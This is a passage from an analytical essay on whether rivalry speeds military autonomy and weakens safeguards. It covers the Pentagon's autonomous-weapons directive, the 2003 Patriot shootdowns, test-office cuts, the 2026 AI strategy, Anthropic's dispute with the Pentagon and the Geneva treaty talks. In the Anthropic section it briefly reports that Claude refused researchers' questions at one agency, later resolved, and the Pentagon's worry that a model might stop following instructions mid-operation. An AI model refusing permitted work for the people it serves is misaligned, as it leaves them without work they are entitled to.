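Rivalry doesn't predict which of these forecasts militaries beat. Strategic Computing and Replicator were both responses to a named competitor, and both were late. Congress's goals had little to do with a competitor's robots, and the military missed those too. AlphaGo came from a commercial laboratory. The AI dogfight is the best evidence that rivalry helps, since the Pentagon was spending on autonomy partly to keep ahead of China and Russia, but the AI also built on methods from companies and universities.

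Actual fighting seems to advance military robotics more than having a rival does. The number of robots in Iraq and drone production in Ukraine both grew suddenly when soldiers were dying and suitable equipment was already for sale. It also helps if developers can train the software cheaply in a simulator.

Rivalry may still have affected a program that missed its goal, because rivalry can make goals more ambitious. Lindsay points out that high hopes for military AI in China and the United States give each a reason to invest, and that contractors and officials gain by overselling it. Without competition from China, Hicks probably wouldn't have promised thousands of drones in two years, and the Pentagon might have fielded fewer than the hundreds it did.

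The choice of cases also affects the result, because famous promises attract attention when they fail and surprises are recorded only when they happen. Nearly all the cases are American, and a weapon that entered service early in secret would look late or absent. A fairer test would check every dated target in one year's budget documents. The GAO's review of 104 expensive programmes comes closer to that. It found that the average delivery time had risen again in 2026, after American officials had been warning about China for more than a decade. But most of those programmes are for conventional ships, aircraft and missiles, so the finding is weak evidence of how quickly a military can buy cheap drones.

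## Safeguards, testing and treaty talks under competitive pressure

The United States publishes more of its rules for autonomous weapons than China or Russia does, so most of the evidence on whether rivalry weakens such rules is American.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Engineers must test each weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get further input from them.

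Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets so much that the weapon falls outside what the officials approved, it must go through both reviews again.

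Several kinds of weapon don't need these approvals, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian guidance systems that steer a drone into a target after the pilot locks on would probably count as semi-autonomous. Supervised systems are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking equipment, not people. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal review. A government that felt strong pressure from a rival could use that waiver without changing the directive.

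An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive "a clarification, not a major change". The revision slightly widened the exemptions, which in the 2012 version had not covered the defence of drones. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it kept the ambiguity about human judgment. Sauer (2016) had already pointed out in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that the Pentagon might decide that the "appropriate" amount of human judgment in some circumstances is none.

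The directive is therefore more permissive than people often assume, but the Pentagon did not abandon it during a decade in which American officials grew steadily more worried about China.

### The Patriot accidents

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show why testing and operator training matter. Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar and can launch missiles automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April the software classified an American F/A-18 fighter as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles shot it down, killing its pilot.

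A British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's electronic identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. They had learned about generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

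The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. A trial of 100 flights would have only about a half per cent chance of revealing a fault that rare, and testers would need about 61,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. No army can afford that many test flights, so testers have to look for rare failures deliberately, for example by flying aircraft with broken identification equipment along the path a missile would take. Operators then need to practise recognising those failures.

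Somebody also has to act on the test results. The board wrote that the identification equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Competition with a rival doesn't explain this neglect, because Patriot had been in service since the 1980s. Under today's directive, Patriot would probably count as a supervised defensive system and need thorough testing but no senior approval.

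### Fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 to 46. Congress had created the office in 1983 because the armed services were testing their own weapons and had an interest in the results. The services still run most of the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports independently on the results. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the standard for realistic testing.

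Hegseth said that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save about $300 million a year. He was also reducing the Pentagon's civilian staff elsewhere, so the cuts would probably have happened in some form without China. They also don't show that any particular weapon skipped a trial. But with half the people, the office can examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely, while the Pentagon is trying to buy hundreds of thousands of drones.

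The law still bars a major programme from full production until it has completed operational testing, and Hegseth can't change that by memorandum. But most cheap drone programmes cost too little to count as major.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed on 9 January, comes closer to what Omohundro predicted. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He also ranked slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", but did not estimate either risk.

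Under the memorandum's heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth also ordered the department to eliminate blockers in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board "with authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Because Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, the board might be able to waive its requirements, though the memorandum doesn't mention the directive.

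Hegseth's order to give the military the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release could also conflict with the directive's reviews. If such a model selected a weapon's targets, each update might change its algorithms enough to require the senior approvals again. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping general-purpose models out of weapons or by freezing the version in each weapon. It could also take a relaxed view of what counts as a substantial change, but that would weaken the safeguard.

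Much of the memorandum concerns less dangerous uses of AI, such as giving three million staff access to chatbots. Taking a year to certify a program for writing reports wastes time and makes nobody safer. But the seven priority projects also include software agents for "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and an effort to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years".

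Hegseth repeatedly described AI as a race and once as an "arms race", but he didn't name China or Russia. He attributed the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America and referred to rivals only as "adversaries" or "the enemy". The memorandum shows that a government has told its officials to accept more risk for the sake of speed and has given competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that a rival's progress caused the order. It also isn't clear that anything will arrive faster than desired, because Hegseth evidently wants speed. The testers and the companies supplying the models might have preferred to wait, and one of those companies objected publicly.

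### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was one of four American AI companies that signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the company says it asked for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights, and that today's models are not "reliable enough" for the weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The objection to the weapons implies that later models could be acceptable, so it is the kind Omohundro had in mind, from a developer that wants more time.

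The talks collapsed. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost about a CNBC interview, notes that this label normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon's main argument is that a military can't depend on a supplier that may refuse it. It told the court that people could die if a model stopped following instructions during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*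 (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the government's version of Claude after delivery.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than the two exceptions the company describes. Yet the military had reportedly used Claude for operational planning, and it used the company's models to support operations against Iran even after the talks failed.

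Anthropic sued over two designations the Pentagon had made under separate laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law requires only a reasonable concern about risk, while the dissenting judge thought it required malicious intent, which neither court had found.

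On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems.

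Neither side's case depends much on a foreign rival. The Pentagon argued about control over its own tools, and an elected government can fairly claim that it, not a contractor, should decide which lawful weapons to use. Anthropic can answer that a company that knows its product is unreliable shouldn't sell it for uses where failure kills people. The dispute also didn't concern a particular weapon awaiting trials.

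Competition between companies mattered more directly. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal probably didn't delay the Pentagon for long, though it lost the company government business. Similarly, restraint by one company achieves little in Gan's model. A binding rule for all suppliers would avoid that problem within one country, but it wouldn't bind other countries.

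### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed an international rule since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none formally objects. Consensus keeps the major military powers in the talks, since nobody can outvote them, but it also lets any one of them block an agreement. If each party had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, a proposal would pass only about 28 per cent of the time.

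The most recent review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. After three years of work on possible elements of an agreement, an expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign for a ban, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start those negotiations.

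About 100 countries favoured legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats argued over a few words until after four in the morning on the last day. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

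That instrument might or might not be binding. The experts can recommend a new protocol to the convention, which would bind the states that ratified it. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that this path is "still open". She called the outcome a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

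States with large arms industries objected and most others didn't, as one would expect if fear of falling behind drives the objections. But a state that expects to benefit from autonomous weapons would object too, whatever its rivals were doing. Russia has also long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. China's position is harder to classify, because since 2018 it has said that it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them as machines that nobody can switch off and that change their own behaviour, and hardly any real weapon would qualify.

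Supporters could take the issue outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, and the assembly votes by majority. When the CCW failed to deal adequately with land mines, Canada and other governments negotiated a ban outside it, which they signed in 1997. Others did the same with cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

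In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine ban treaty. Russia had never joined and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. This is some of the clearest evidence that a rival's weapons can make states drop a safeguard they had already accepted, although it took a large war nearby.

### Agreements outside the convention

Governments considered less demanding commitments at other talks in 2026. In February, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding declaration on responsible use, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not, although the United States had supported similar declarations at the 2023 and 2024 summits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want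 to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

The United States and China announced in September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Neither measure limits weapons, but the channel might help in a crisis. If one side's drone attacked by mistake, its government could quickly say so, though the other side would have to believe it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more specifically that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise requires little of either country, since neither is known to want AI to make that decision.

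### Battleships and missile defences

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they considered very important. Britain and Germany failed to limit their fleets in 1912, but ten years later Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some of them unfinished, and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years.

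The cost of building warships made this possible. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War, the navy was taking about a third of Japan's budget, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet American admirals had planned. Each government could also see that the United States would win an unlimited race if it chose to. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew how small a share Japan would accept.

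The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. Governments reported the ships they began and finished, and naval attachés could check the number because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that many people can see. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, so navies competed by building cruisers instead. Weight was harder to check than number, and Italy and Japan built some cruisers well over the limit. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the restrictions lapsed at the end of 1936.

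The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site. Two years later they reduced this to one site each. Both countries had reason to think that a large defensive system would be expensive and unreliable, and that the other side would respond by building more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them, and it set up a commission to discuss complaints.

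One of the matters before the commission was a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which American satellites photographed in 1983. The treaty did not permit a radar in that location. It was not yet working, so the United States had time to protest without rushing to build something in return. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea.

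### Why software is harder to check

Both treaties limited large objects that took years to build. By contrast, Sauer, who supports a ban, acknowledges that full autonomy in a weapon eventually comes down to "merely flipping a software switch". An inspector who found the switch off could not tell whether it would be turned on the next day.

The ABM Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from giving ordinary air defence missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or testing them for that purpose. The two governments argued about which tests broke this rule, but they could at least track each other's test flights. A similar limit on what targeting software can do would be harder to verify, because developers can test it in a simulator, where no outsider can watch.

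One answer is to regulate how armies use weapons instead of which weapons they own. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon keep a record of who authorised an attack and what information that person had. The state would keep the record secret but give inspectors a short code computed from it. Any later change to the record would produce a different code, so after a suspicious attack the state could open the record and prove that it was unaltered. The scheme would protect military secrets fairly well, but it can't prove that a person thought before authorising an attack, and a state could cheat by keeping some of its drones outside the scheme.

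States find it harder to sustain restraint when violations are detected slowly, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that a state had used banned weapons might still come from wreckage, captured drones and intercepted video, which Ukraine and Russia already study closely. But most of this evidence would come after a war had begun, when a violated treaty is least able to restrain anyone.

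### Would a treaty be worth having?

Opponents of a treaty can argue that a secretive rival might cheat for years, while democracies with a free press would find it hard to do so. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after Moscow signed the 1972 ban. A broad ban could also remove useful weapons. Ships need automatic defences against missiles, and Ukraine wants drones that can finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut off the pilot. Some supporters of autonomy add that machines feel neither fear nor anger and could hold their fire longer than a frightened soldier, which might save civilians, but software that can't tell soldiers from civilians doesn't yet offer that benefit.

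Supporters can reply that imperfectly verified rules often do some good. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without any inspections, and armies have not used them on a significant scale. Sauer warns that this precedent is limited, because autonomous weapons are more useful and their technology has many civilian buyers. Still, a treaty would give generals and engineers a reason to refuse illegal orders, discourage exports, and slow the spread of such weapons to armed groups. Sauer also argued in 2016 that a ban is easiest while nobody has the weapons. That argument is weaker now, since activists say armed drones have already attacked targets independently in a few cases.

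How much a treaty could do also depends on what governments would prefer if they trusted each other. In March 2016 Bob Work said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in areas such as electronic warfare where events move faster than people can react, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to delegate. A government that would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same is in a stag hunt, so a treaty that reassured it could be enough. If a government wants autonomous weapons even if its rivals give them up, better inspection would remove its excuse for refusing a treaty but would not change what it wants.

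A narrower rule might attract more of the states that objected in Geneva. Sauer mentions one that would permit autonomous attacks on equipment but not on people. Directive 3000.09 already makes a similar distinction in its exemptions, so the idea would be familiar to the United States. The rule would allow most missile defences and clearly prohibit drones that hunt individual soldiers. The distinction can be hard to apply, however, because tanks and aircraft have people inside them, and the Patriot operators in 2003 thought they were firing at equipment.
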